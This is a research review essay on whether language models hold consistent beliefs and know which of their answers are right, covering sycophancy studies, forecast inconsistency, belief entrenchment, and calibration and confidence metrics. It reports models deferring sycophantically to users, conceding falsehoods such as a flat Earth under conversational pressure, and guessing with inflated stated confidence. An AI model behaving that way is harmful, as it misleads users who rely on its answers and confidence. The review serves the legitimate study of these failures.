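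Agents do not reliably draw conclusions that follow their data unless prompted to. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that they lack scientists' habit of asking what the evidence would look like if the hypothesis were wrong, a habit that people also need training to acquire. Some researchers therefore build this question into the task. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) tests whether models can state in advance which results would count against a proposal. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) requires an agent to give a next step and a predicted result for each explanation, so that a different result refutes the explanation.

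POPPER, a system that Kexin Huang and colleagues published in 2025, goes further by running a series of statistical tests on a hypothesis and combining their results. It converts each test's result into an e-value, a number that would be at most 1 on average if there were no real effect. It then multiplies the e-values together. If there is no real effect and the tests are valid, the chance that the product ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$:

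$$\Pr\left[\,e_1 \times e_2 \times \cdots \times e_n \geq \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } n\right] \leq \alpha$$

The product of the e-values has to reach 20 to keep the risk of a false positive to 5%. Tests with e-values of 2, 4 and 3 would be enough, since their product is 24. An agent can stop after any test without raising the risk above 5%, whereas repeating ordinary tests until one gives a significant result would raise it.

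According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with PhDs and in much less time. But it only analyses existing databases. For example, healthier people might spend more time outdoors, which raises their vitamin D, and also be depressed less often. In that case, further analyses of one survey may never show whether vitamin D itself affects depression. Fa and Culjak therefore want agents to design new experiments that can tell competing explanations apart.

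An agent that chooses its own tests might choose easy ones, or run a severe test and then explain away the result. Researchers could check for this by secretly reversing the data in one of the tests. An agent that takes the test seriously should then lower its confidence in the hypothesis, or at least report the conflict and give a reason for distrusting the data.

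## Does a model hold a consistent view or follow the conversation?

A historian who thinks that astronauts landed on the Moon will say so to a student, a colleague and someone who insists that NASA faked it. Evidence could change her mind, but she would then give all three the new answer. A common criticism of language models is that they have no such view, and that their answers follow the conversation rather than a theory of the subject, so a different conversation can produce a different answer. Sokol and colleagues, who got models to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, come close to this criticism when they write that for current models it is "argument all the way down".

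A model may be right to change its answer during a conversation, because the user may have supplied evidence. The criticism that it follows the conversation instead of holding a consistent view is right only if its answers in separate conversations don't fit together, or if they change by more than the conversation justifies. A model can also make the opposite mistake and ignore what the conversation has already settled.

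### Accepting a premise or questioning it

In *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, Larson distinguishes epistemic evaluation, which is asking whether to accept a claim, from conditional reasoning, which is taking the claim as given and asking what follows from it. If a physician says that a biopsy confirmed skin cancer, people normally discuss treatment and prognosis. They don't ask whether there was a biopsy unless something gives them reason to doubt it.

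Larson complains that language models often go back to evaluating a premise after the conversation has moved on to its consequences. He suspects this comes from training, which rewards caution about unsupported claims. This is nearly the opposite of following the conversation, since a model that accepted whatever the user said would accept the premise at once.

The best reply to Larson is that models can reason from a premise when the user makes clear that it is one. Cohen and colleagues got their best results by putting "Imagine that" before a false fact, and the models that Filbry and colleagues tested could work out the right probabilities from stipulated facts about invented proteins. Questioning a premise can also be sensible. The physician in Larson's example has presumably read the biopsy report, but a model has only the user's word for it. Still, Larson argues that people rarely need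 to say which kind of reasoning they want, though he doesn't report how often models get this wrong.

### What a user believes and what is true

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to Larson's distinction. In one question, a user says "I believe that the word 'octothorpe' is another name for the % symbol" and then asks whether she believes this. An octothorpe is the # symbol, but the answer is yes because she has just said she believes it. GPT-4o answered no because the belief was incorrect. It evaluated the claim when it only needed to take the user's word about her own belief.

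Suzgun and colleagues built their test, KaBLE, by collecting 500 true statements from ten subjects and altering each one slightly to make a false version. For example, engineers invented QR codes in Japan in 1994, and the false version changes the country to the UK. They turned these 1,000 statements into 13,000 questions about what is true, what someone believes and what someone knows, then tested 15 models from families such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.

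When users stated a true belief and asked whether they held it, the models correctly confirmed that they did 92.1% of the time. When the belief was false, this fell to 54.4%. The models did better with other people's false beliefs, at 80.7%. It is odd to state a belief and then ask whether you hold it, and a person might reasonably guess that the user really wants to know whether the belief is true. But it is just as odd to ask this about someone else's belief, so the oddness can't fully explain why the models did worse with the user's own false beliefs. Perhaps their training had taught them to correct users' mistakes.

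GPT-4o made a similar error with a true belief about a recent event. A user said she believed that Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, then asked GPT-4o whether she believed it. The model said no, because it had no information that they had won. A reader of Larson's essay similarly describes models arguing with a premise because their training data are out of date.

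Models also accepted claims they should have questioned. When a user said she believed that a group of flamingos is called a "conspiracy" (the usual word is "flamboyance") and asked if this was true, Llama 3 said it was, explaining that flamingos are known for "secretive and coordinated behaviors". This may be deference to the user, but the model might have given the same answer if she hadn't stated her belief. All the models in the study date from October 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

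### Bets that are certain to lose

If a model has a view about the future, the probabilities it gives to different users should fit together. There is an exact test for this. Suppose that either A or B will happen, but not both, and that someone gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5. Now offer him a ticket that pays £1 if A happens. By his own estimate it is worth 60p, so he should be willing to pay that much. He should also be willing to pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if B happens. If he buys both, exactly one of them will pay, so his overall result is

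$$1 - (0.6 + 0.5) = -0.1$$

He loses 10p whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. If his probabilities had added up to 0.95, he could have lost 5p by selling both tickets instead. Nobody can make a Dutch book against someone whose probabilities obey all the rules of probability, so finding one shows that a person's or a model's probabilities break a rule.

Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen2.5-32B. They tested three rules with ten scenarios each. The table gives an example of Gemini breaking each rule when it answered the two questions in separate conversations.

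| Rule | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? 55% |
| An event is at least as probable as a more specific version of it | Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? 80% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures before 2027? 10% |

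When each question was asked in a new conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. When related questions were asked in the same conversation, violations fell sharply for all three models. Gemini broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios, and Gemma in one.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation that separate conversations share. The high rate of violations is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they counted any difference, such as 30% for one wording and 35% for another. The software also picked tokens partly at random, so a model might have given two different answers to exactly the same question. But some differences were large. Gemini gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% probability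 that it would not, which add up to 123%.

The good results within a conversation don't show that the models had a settled estimate either. Once a model has written 35%, that number is in its context, and the model can subtract it from 100% to answer the second question. If the first answer had happened to be 12%, the second could have been 88%, and the pair would still have passed the test.

Two people who ask the same model for forecasts can't assume that both answers come from one consistent set of probabilities. The model might still have a rough view that lasts, just as a cheap thermometer's readings vary slightly but may average close to the real temperature. To test this, researchers could ask each question many times and check whether the average answers for a claim and its negation add up to about 100%.

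Sokol and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models were reasonably consistent about simple factual topics across rewordings and translations, but less so about controversial ones. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit list of beliefs that a research agent can carry from one conversation to the next.

### How much weight a user's opinion deserves

A model that becomes more confident when a user agrees with it may just be using the opinion as evidence. Suppose that a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7, and then a user says she believes it. On questions like this one, she is right 60% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Her opinion is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and by Bayes' rule the odds should become

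$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} = 3.5$$

This is a probability of about 0.78. If the model goes to 0.95 instead, it has moved much further than her opinion justifies, which is sycophancy. She would have to be right about 89% of the time to justify 0.95. The calculation assumes that her opinion is independent of the evidence the model already has. If she is only repeating an article that the model has read, it should stay at 0.7.

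Researchers usually don't know how reliable a user is, so they can't do this calculation. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, get round the problem by comparing a model's answers in three situations:

1. The model reads some evidence and gives the probability of an outcome, without anyone's opinion.
2. The prompt adds that a named person believes the outcome will occur.
3. The prompt says "I believe" instead, so the opinion is the user's own.

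If the model knows nothing about either person, the two opinions should have about the same effect. Any extra change between the second and third situations is therefore a sign of sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues asked models to predict how conversations would end, judge whether actions were moral, and judge whether behaviour would be acceptable in a given country. The table shows how much opinions changed the models' log odds on average. For comparison, the user who is right 60% of the time should change them by 0.41.

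| Model | From no opinion to another person's | From another person's to the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All six models moved further in response to the user's opinion than to another person's, and each difference was statistically significant. The small Llama models barely responded to another person's opinion but responded strongly to the user's. The difference was slight for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

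Users' opinions did not have an excessive effect overall on most of these models. GPT-4o mini moved by 0.40 on average, which is about right if users are 60% reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 0.15, as if users were right only 54% of the time. An average can hide some very large movements, but the main problem in these results is that the models gave the same opinion different weight depending on whose it was.

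Even this difference might sometimes be reasonable, because a user who describes a moral dilemma may know more about it than a stranger. The comparison could also miss some sycophancy, because a user who mentions only one person's opinion may seem to share it. Atwell and colleagues expected some effect of this kind.

They also measured whether users' opinions made the models less Bayesian. They asked each model for the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs, calculated what its answer should have been, and compared this with its actual answer. When a model had already overreacted to the evidence, moving towards the user's opinion increased its error. When it had underreacted, the move usually reduced its error, though for the wrong reason. This is mostly arithmetic, since an answer that is already too far in one direction gets worse if it moves further that way. The calculated answer also leaves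 out the user's opinion, so even the reasonable move from 0.7 to 0.78 could count as an error.

Atwell and colleagues then trained the smallest Llama model on answers that were close to Bayesian. After one kind of training, the extra movement towards the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of another person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The two opinions now had more similar effects on the model's answers, partly because the other person's effect had grown.

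### Pressure that contains no evidence

In the sycophancy tests, the user gave an opinion once. Sokol and colleagues pressed models for up to 20 turns on claims that a model should have had no reason to doubt. They wanted to know whether models have core beliefs, which people protect because other beliefs depend on them. Giving up $2 + 2 = 4$ would also mean giving up counting and measurement, so someone who can't find the flaw in a clever argument against it should still conclude that there is one.

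The researchers used four kinds of pressure:

- **Doubts about the model's knowledge.** The user says that the model only repeats its training data and can't check them, so it should be equally uncertain about everything.
- **Appeals to the relationship.** The user asks the model to trust her over the "anonymous texts" it learned from.
- **Use of earlier concessions.** If the model has accepted a 50% probability for one claim, the user demands that it do the same for the next.
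- **Comments on how the model argues.** The user says that it always concedes a point, puts both sides on the same level and then escapes.

Appeals to the relationship were enough to make all eight older models give in. DeepSeek Reasoner wrote "The Earth is flat" after the user asked it to take a risk "just between us". GPT-4o went on to describe a flat world with a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. Some of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals. They gave in only after the user argued that they couldn't justify their own reasoning, and the most resistant ones only after she also criticised how they argued.

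According to Sokol and colleagues, the models kept a claim as long as they had a reply to the argument against it and withdrew it when they had none left. None of them said that it couldn't answer the argument but still believed the claim. This is the study's best evidence that the models were following the argument rather than defending a fixed position.

The test was very demanding, however. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving in if it did so in any run. They also counted suspending judgement as giving in, so their main results don't separate a model that says the Earth is flat from one that says it can't be sure of anything, which is a much less serious mistake. The paper is inconsistent about whether each conversation stopped when the model gave in or continued for all 20 turns.

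Some models may have been playing along. One prompt included an instruction to state the false claim plainly, with "No caveats", and developers train models to follow instructions. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they couldn't detect pretence that the model didn't mention. They also didn't test people. After 20 rounds of sceptical argument, a philosophy student might well agree that she can't be certain the Earth is round, but still act as if it is.

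To find out whether a model gives core beliefs special protection, researchers would have to apply the same pressure to unimportant claims and see whether it gives those up sooner. Sokol and colleagues didn't do this, but they mention an earlier study by Kim and Thorne that compared central facts with peripheral ones. In that study, models sometimes protected the central facts but often treated all claims as equally open to revision.

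The experiment also gives some evidence that models have lasting views. At the start of each new conversation, the models again rejected the false claim, often in words like "absolutely incorrect", so their starting answers on these subjects were consistent, unlike their forecasts. The pressure changed what a model said later in one conversation but couldn't change its parameters, so the next user would initially get the answer that the Earth is round.

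### When revisions are predictable

A model can also go wrong by holding on to its first answer. Anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident today. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7 and is about to read a report. She thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it will raise her probability to 0.9 and a one-third chance that it will lower it to 0.3. Her average expected probability is

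$$\frac{2}{3} \times 0.9 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0.3 = 0.7$$

which is where she started. If the average had come to 0.8, she would already have had reason to say 0.8. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It implies that nobody should be able to predict from her starting probability alone whether she will go up or down.

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used this property to test the written reasoning of language models. Write $b$ for the probability at one step of the reasoning and $\Delta b$ for the change that follows. They fitted a straight line to many such pairs:

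$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + M\,b$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score, and for a Bayesian it should be about zero. If $M$ is positive, high probabilities tend to rise compared with low ones, so the reasoning entrenches what the model already leaned towards. With a score of 0.1, for example, the average change in a belief that starts at 0.8 will be 0.06 higher than in one that starts at 0.2. A single case can't show entrenchment, because someone who becomes more confident in her first view may have found good evidence for it.

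In the tests, six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, forecast events that took place after their training data ended, gave opinions on disputed questions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper after reading its reviews. Some reasoned step by step, and others debated with a copy of themselves. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and estimated the probability after each step.

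For step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, area and instructions had a positive score. The average was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for the disputed questions. Each score covers a single step, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Debate reduced the effect, but telling the models to be critical of their first opinion made little difference overall. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason, entrenched its beliefs less than the other models did.

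In forecasting, models and instructions with scores further from zero also tended to produce less accurate predictions. At a score of around 0.04, step-by-step forecasts were worse than giving every event a probability of 50%. This suggests the score reflects a real fault in the reasoning, although some other weakness could cause both the entrenchment and the poor forecasts.

The three negative scores are hard to explain. In all three cases, the models were judging papers, and He and colleagues had told them to argue only for their existing belief. That instruction should have produced the most entrenchment.

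Another difficulty is that the probabilities came from GPT-4o as an outside reader, not from the models themselves. A writer who has already made up her mind may begin cautiously and state her conclusion only at the end. A reader would grow more confident along the way, and the score would be positive even though the writer's belief never changed. In a comparison by He and colleagues, GPT-4o's estimates correlated with those of two human readers at 0.88 and 0.72. This shows that people read the reasoning in much the same way as GPT-4o, but they might be misled in the same way too.

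Entrenchment can be consistent with the claim that models follow the conversation, because a model's own earlier sentences are part of its context. If it has just written three reasons for expecting a candidate to win, the most natural continuation may be a fourth. A model could therefore be both too easily influenced by a user and too unlikely to revise its first answer, because it gives too much weight to the text already in its context.

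### Holding a theory against the data

It isn't always a mistake to keep a view that the evidence seems to contradict. By 1900, many people had tried and failed to build a powered aeroplane, which could have suggested that nobody ever would. The Wright brothers still worked out which problems they had to solve, ran their own experiments and flew in 1903. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued in 2024 that people can hold a theory against the existing data but language models cannot.

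This is plausible because a model learns to predict text that people have already written, and in 1900 much of the text about flying machines would have been discouraging. The transformer that predicted orbits without finding the law of gravity also shows that a model can fit existing data very well without learning a theory that goes beyond them.

Zhang and Li's research agents often kept the expected answer after the researchers had reversed the data, so the argument is too strong if it means that models always follow the data in front of them. But the answer those agents kept was textbook biology, whereas the Wright brothers were defending something that nobody had yet achieved.

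Nothing seems to prevent a model from defending an unpopular claim. Slocum and colleagues chose a false claim and trained models on 40,000 documents that supported it. The models mostly kept the claim when another model argued against it, but this doesn't show that a model could come up with a new theory, notice that the evidence against it was weak, and look for better evidence.

Researchers could test part of this by giving a research agent a true but unpopular hypothesis, along with early data that count against it only because an instrument was faulty. A good agent would design an experiment that exposed the fault. The researchers would also have to test the agent with a false hypothesis and sound data, since an agent that defended the hypothesis in both cases would be ignoring the evidence.

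## Can a model tell which of its answers are right?

A model that is often wrong can still be useful if its confidence is lower when it is wrong. A doctor could then check the doubtful answers herself and accept the rest. This works only if the model's confidence is about right on average and also separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Calibration error

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 90% each, and 70 of them are right. At that confidence 90 should have been right, so the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Most models vary their confidence, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, measure the gap in each bin and average the gaps. They call the result the expected calibration error:

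$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in a bin, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. The 100 answers in the example all fall in one bin, so the error is $|0.7 - 0.9| = 0.2$. If the model gave another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 60 of those were right, the error over all 200 would be 0.1.

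### Calibration without discrimination

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 quiz questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. Its calibration error is zero, but a reader can't tell which answers to trust. Now suppose it gives the same answers, but with 90% confidence for 50 of them, 45 of which are right, and 30% for the other 50, 15 of which are right. The calibration error is still zero, but the reader can now accept the 50 confident answers and expect only five mistakes.

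Discrimination is a model's ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers measure it with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right. It is 0.5 for the model that always states 60%, and about 0.81 for the one that states 90% or 30%.

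The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ in each answer and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. On the quiz, stating 60% for every answer scores 0.24, while stating 90% for some answers and 30% for others scores 0.15. The overconfident model, which stated 90% each time and got 70 answers right, scores 0.25, the same as if it had stated 50% every time.

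Poor calibration is easier to correct than a failure to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If an overconfident model is right 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence, someone who has kept a record of its answers can read "90%" as 70%. This kind of correction wouldn't help with a model that states 60% for everything, because its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are more likely to be right.

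### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Multiple-choice questions give the most direct measure of a model's confidence. Researchers label the options with letters, ask the model for a letter, and look up the probability it gave that letter as the next token. They often rescale the probabilities using a separate set of questions. Confidence is harder to measure when the model answers in its own words, because it may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" even if it gives almost no probability to anyone else. Many companies also don't let outsiders see their models' token probabilities.

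Anyone can use the simpler method of asking the model how confident it is. After the model answers a question, researchers ask it for a percentage or a phrase such as "very likely". But this reply is also generated text, and things other than the evidence can affect it. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues told GPT-4o and two other models to answer as an expert, a layman, or people of different ages, genders and races. The models' stated confidence followed stereotypes about these people.

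The remaining method looks at how far a model agrees with itself:

1. Ask the same question several times, with the software picking tokens partly at random.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson" count as the same answer. Another language model can do this by judging whether each answer implies the other.
3. Work out the share $p_g$ of answers in each group $g$ and calculate the semantic entropy:

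$$H = -\sum_{g} p_g \ln p_g$$

If all ten answers to "Who was the third US president?" mean Jefferson, the entropy is 0. If six mean Jefferson, three mean Adams and one means Monroe, it is about 0.90. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten different ways of writing "Jefferson" would look like complete disagreement.

Two examples from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) show where this works and where it fails. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, so the entropy was 1.10. They also asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, but the entropy of two groups can't be more than 0.69, which is lower than in the Jefferson example, where most of the answers were right. As MIT Jameel Clinic's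 *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out, repeating a question measures the model's confidence in itself, and a model can be confident but wrong.

The methods can therefore disagree about a single answer. A model might give "Jefferson" a token probability of 0.6, generate that name in six answers out of ten, and still output a stated confidence of 95%. Only checking many answers for correctness could show which method is best calibrated.

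### What "mostly know what they know" meant

Early language models were poorly calibrated. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that models such as Google's T5 could answer questions well, but that their probabilities often didn't match their accuracy. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported much better calibration in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of which had gone through only the first stage of training, predicting text.

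On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got worse, and even the largest model chose this option too rarely. Judging which option is best seems easier for a model than judging whether any of them is right.

Kadavath and colleagues next tested whether a model could judge its own answers. They showed it a question with an answer it had written, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "true". Without worked examples in the context, this probability was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. With examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that the model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. Showing the model several of its own answers to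 the question before it judged one also helped, at least when the answers were short.

Finally, the researchers trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before answering it. They collected 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the model learned to give that question a probability of about two-thirds. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. But when it had to predict whether it could supply the missing last word of a passage, the AUROC was only 0.61, and the probabilities were far too low. Training it on both tasks raised that AUROC to 0.85. The "mostly" in the paper's title is fair, because the models predicted their own success well on familiar kinds of question but much less reliably on others.

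A model could also do well on this test by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues took two models trained on different text and compared their predictions on questions that only one of them got right. The model that got the question right had given itself a higher probability of doing so than the other model had, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points on average. So the predictions contained some information about the particular model, but much of their success may have come from recognising questions that are hard for everyone.

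### Why training and grading reward guessing

Later stages of training can damage a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training and much less so after reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its responses. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem in Anthropic's models but largely fixed it with a single adjustment that made the probabilities less extreme. With two options, that adjustment would turn 99% into about 86%. Reinforcement learning had evidently exaggerated the models' confidence, but their confidence still carried information about which answers were right.

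Kalai and colleagues argue that a model should be expected to give some false answers even before this later training. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from general patterns, so it has to have learned the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, by their argument the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear only once matter because they indicate how many facts the text leaves out, just as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species can expect that there are more to find.

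A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be bad at predicting text, which is what the first stage of training rewards. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that never makes errors cannot be calibrated, in a weak sense of the word. Calibration in this sense only requires that the same share of the training text and of the model's own output fall above a single probability threshold, so even a model that gave every possible text the same probability would be calibrated. Their result therefore explains why models produce false statements, but not why a chatbot says it is 95% confident in one.

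Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after later training because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

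They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but that would make guessing worthwhile from a confidence of two-thirds.) A model with a confidence of 0.6 would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, and one with a confidence of 0.9 would expect to gain 0.6.

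The calculation shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how much benchmarks influence the way developers train models. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, instead blames the people who rank responses during training, because they tend to prefer a complete, confident answer to an admission of doubt. Both explanations fit the change in GPT-4, and both could be true. Kalai and colleagues' argument explains why a model would guess instead of saying "I don't know" better than it explains why the model would inflate its stated confidence, since it could guess and still honestly say it was only 10% sure. Human rankings could explain both the guessing and the inflated percentages.

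Penalizing wrong answers helps only if the model has some information about which of its answers are right. If the model is equally confident in every answer, a penalty can make it answer everything or nothing, but can't make it withhold only the wrong answers.

### Sticking to an answer and giving it up

Confidence also depends on whether the model can see its earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, using questions about the latitude of cities. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 first chose between two latitudes, and the researchers recorded its token probabilities. They then asked again, with or without its first answer in the context. The second prompt also included another model's accuracy and sometimes its answer. The researchers invented this other model, so they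 could control whether it agreed with Gemma.

Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. The table shows how many percentage points Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below what Bayes' rule required.

| Other model's advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
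| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

A model's own earlier answer is not new evidence, so seeing it should make no difference. The rise of 21 points is therefore plain overconfidence. Disagreement had the opposite effect. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

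When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it changed its confidence after disagreement by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have. A change that large would lower the confidence of the model in the example to about 37%, and it would switch to the other answer. After agreement, Gemma changed its confidence by only 1.10 times as much as it should have.

This unequal response differs from ordinary sycophancy, in which a model also overweights agreement. When the first answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, the two large errors partly cancelled out, which is why the final confidence in the table is only 9 points too high.

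To test whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer, Kumaran and colleagues gave it an easy task, deciding which of two numbers was even, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma usually corrected the answer, so it was still reading the question. When they told Gemma that the visible latitude answer came from another model of similar size, it no longer tended to stick to that answer. It chose a different one 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. One would expect nearly the reverse from a good reasoner, because another model's answer is at least some evidence.

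*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found the same preference in six newer open models, which gave their own answers up to 26% higher confidence than identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it reduced the overconfidence without retraining. A chatbot's confidence therefore depends on who seems to have given the answer as well as on how good the answer is.

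### Knowing when to stop

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested whether models could list everything they know about a subject and notice when they have run out. They invented up to 64,000 people, each with one to eight diary entries, and fine-tuned models on the entries as separate documents. They then asked the models for all of one person's entries in order. They counted an answer as right only if it had the right number of entries and no errors in their content.

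Small models stopped after a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or making up extra ones. Larger models learned to stop at the right point, although the size needed depended on their design and the number of diaries. Accuracy did not fall when the model had to recall more entries.

Nothing in a person's last diary entry marked it as the last, so a model couldn't learn when to stop from that document alone. But it had learned how to do the task from the complete lists it saw during training for most of the other people. The result shows that a model's output can depend on how much it has learned, but not that the model could have stated the number in advance or said how sure it was. The largest of these models had only about 3 billion parameters.

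### What stated confidence predicts

If a model's stated confidence is an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, it should predict whether the answer is right at least as well as it predicts anything else. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in eight models, including Google's Gemma 4 and a preview of Gemini Flash 3. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The model was not told about this choice before it stated its confidence.

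In the four models that answered without written reasoning, token probabilities predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence did worse, at 0.51 to 0.68. On one test, Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 out of 100 for over 98% of its answers, and those scores couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Across all eight models, stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was right, by 0.16 on average.

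Confidence can be expected to predict whether a model abstains better than whether its answer is right. If a model gave every answer above a certain confidence and abstained otherwise, its confidence would predict abstention perfectly, even though some of the answers it gave would be wrong. Kumaran therefore looked at the models without written reasoning and removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a typical AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for right answers was 0.49, no better than chance. So part of stated confidence seems to be something like a readiness to commit to an answer, which has little to do with the evidence for that answer.

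Probing Gemma 4's activations gave a similar result. Immediately after the model answered, a probe could predict whether it would later abstain (AUROC about 0.94) much better than whether the answer was right (about 0.66). Altering the activations along a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

The comparison between stated confidence and token probabilities is less clear for models that write out their reasoning before answering. In four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two in such models, stated confidence was better at picking out right answers. The reasoning may already have settled on an answer before the model writes it, so the probability of the last token doesn't show earlier doubts. Asking the model how confident it is may then be the better method, even though its reply partly reflects how committed it is to the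 answer.

Every model abstained more often when it was wrong than when it was right, but only by 3 to 26 percentage points. The lowest accuracy of any reasoning model on a test was 7%. No reasoning model abstained on more than 46% of the questions in any test, so the model with 7% accuracy must have answered nearly half the questions wrongly without abstaining.

Other results suggest that models' confidence often doesn't reflect how difficult a question is or how much information they have. Xu and colleagues found that models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's does. Tahermazandarani (2026) reports in *When Confidence Fails* that models are overconfident when clinical information is missing. For example, a model that diagnoses a child with measles should at least be less sure of that answer when the rash is removed from the child's record.

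*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared people with several chatbots and found both largely overconfident. When judging how well they had done after answering, people were overconfident in three of five studies and underconfident in two, while ChatGPT and Google's chatbot were more consistently overconfident. Anthropic's Sonnet was an exception, underestimating its performance in both studies where it predicted how well it would do.

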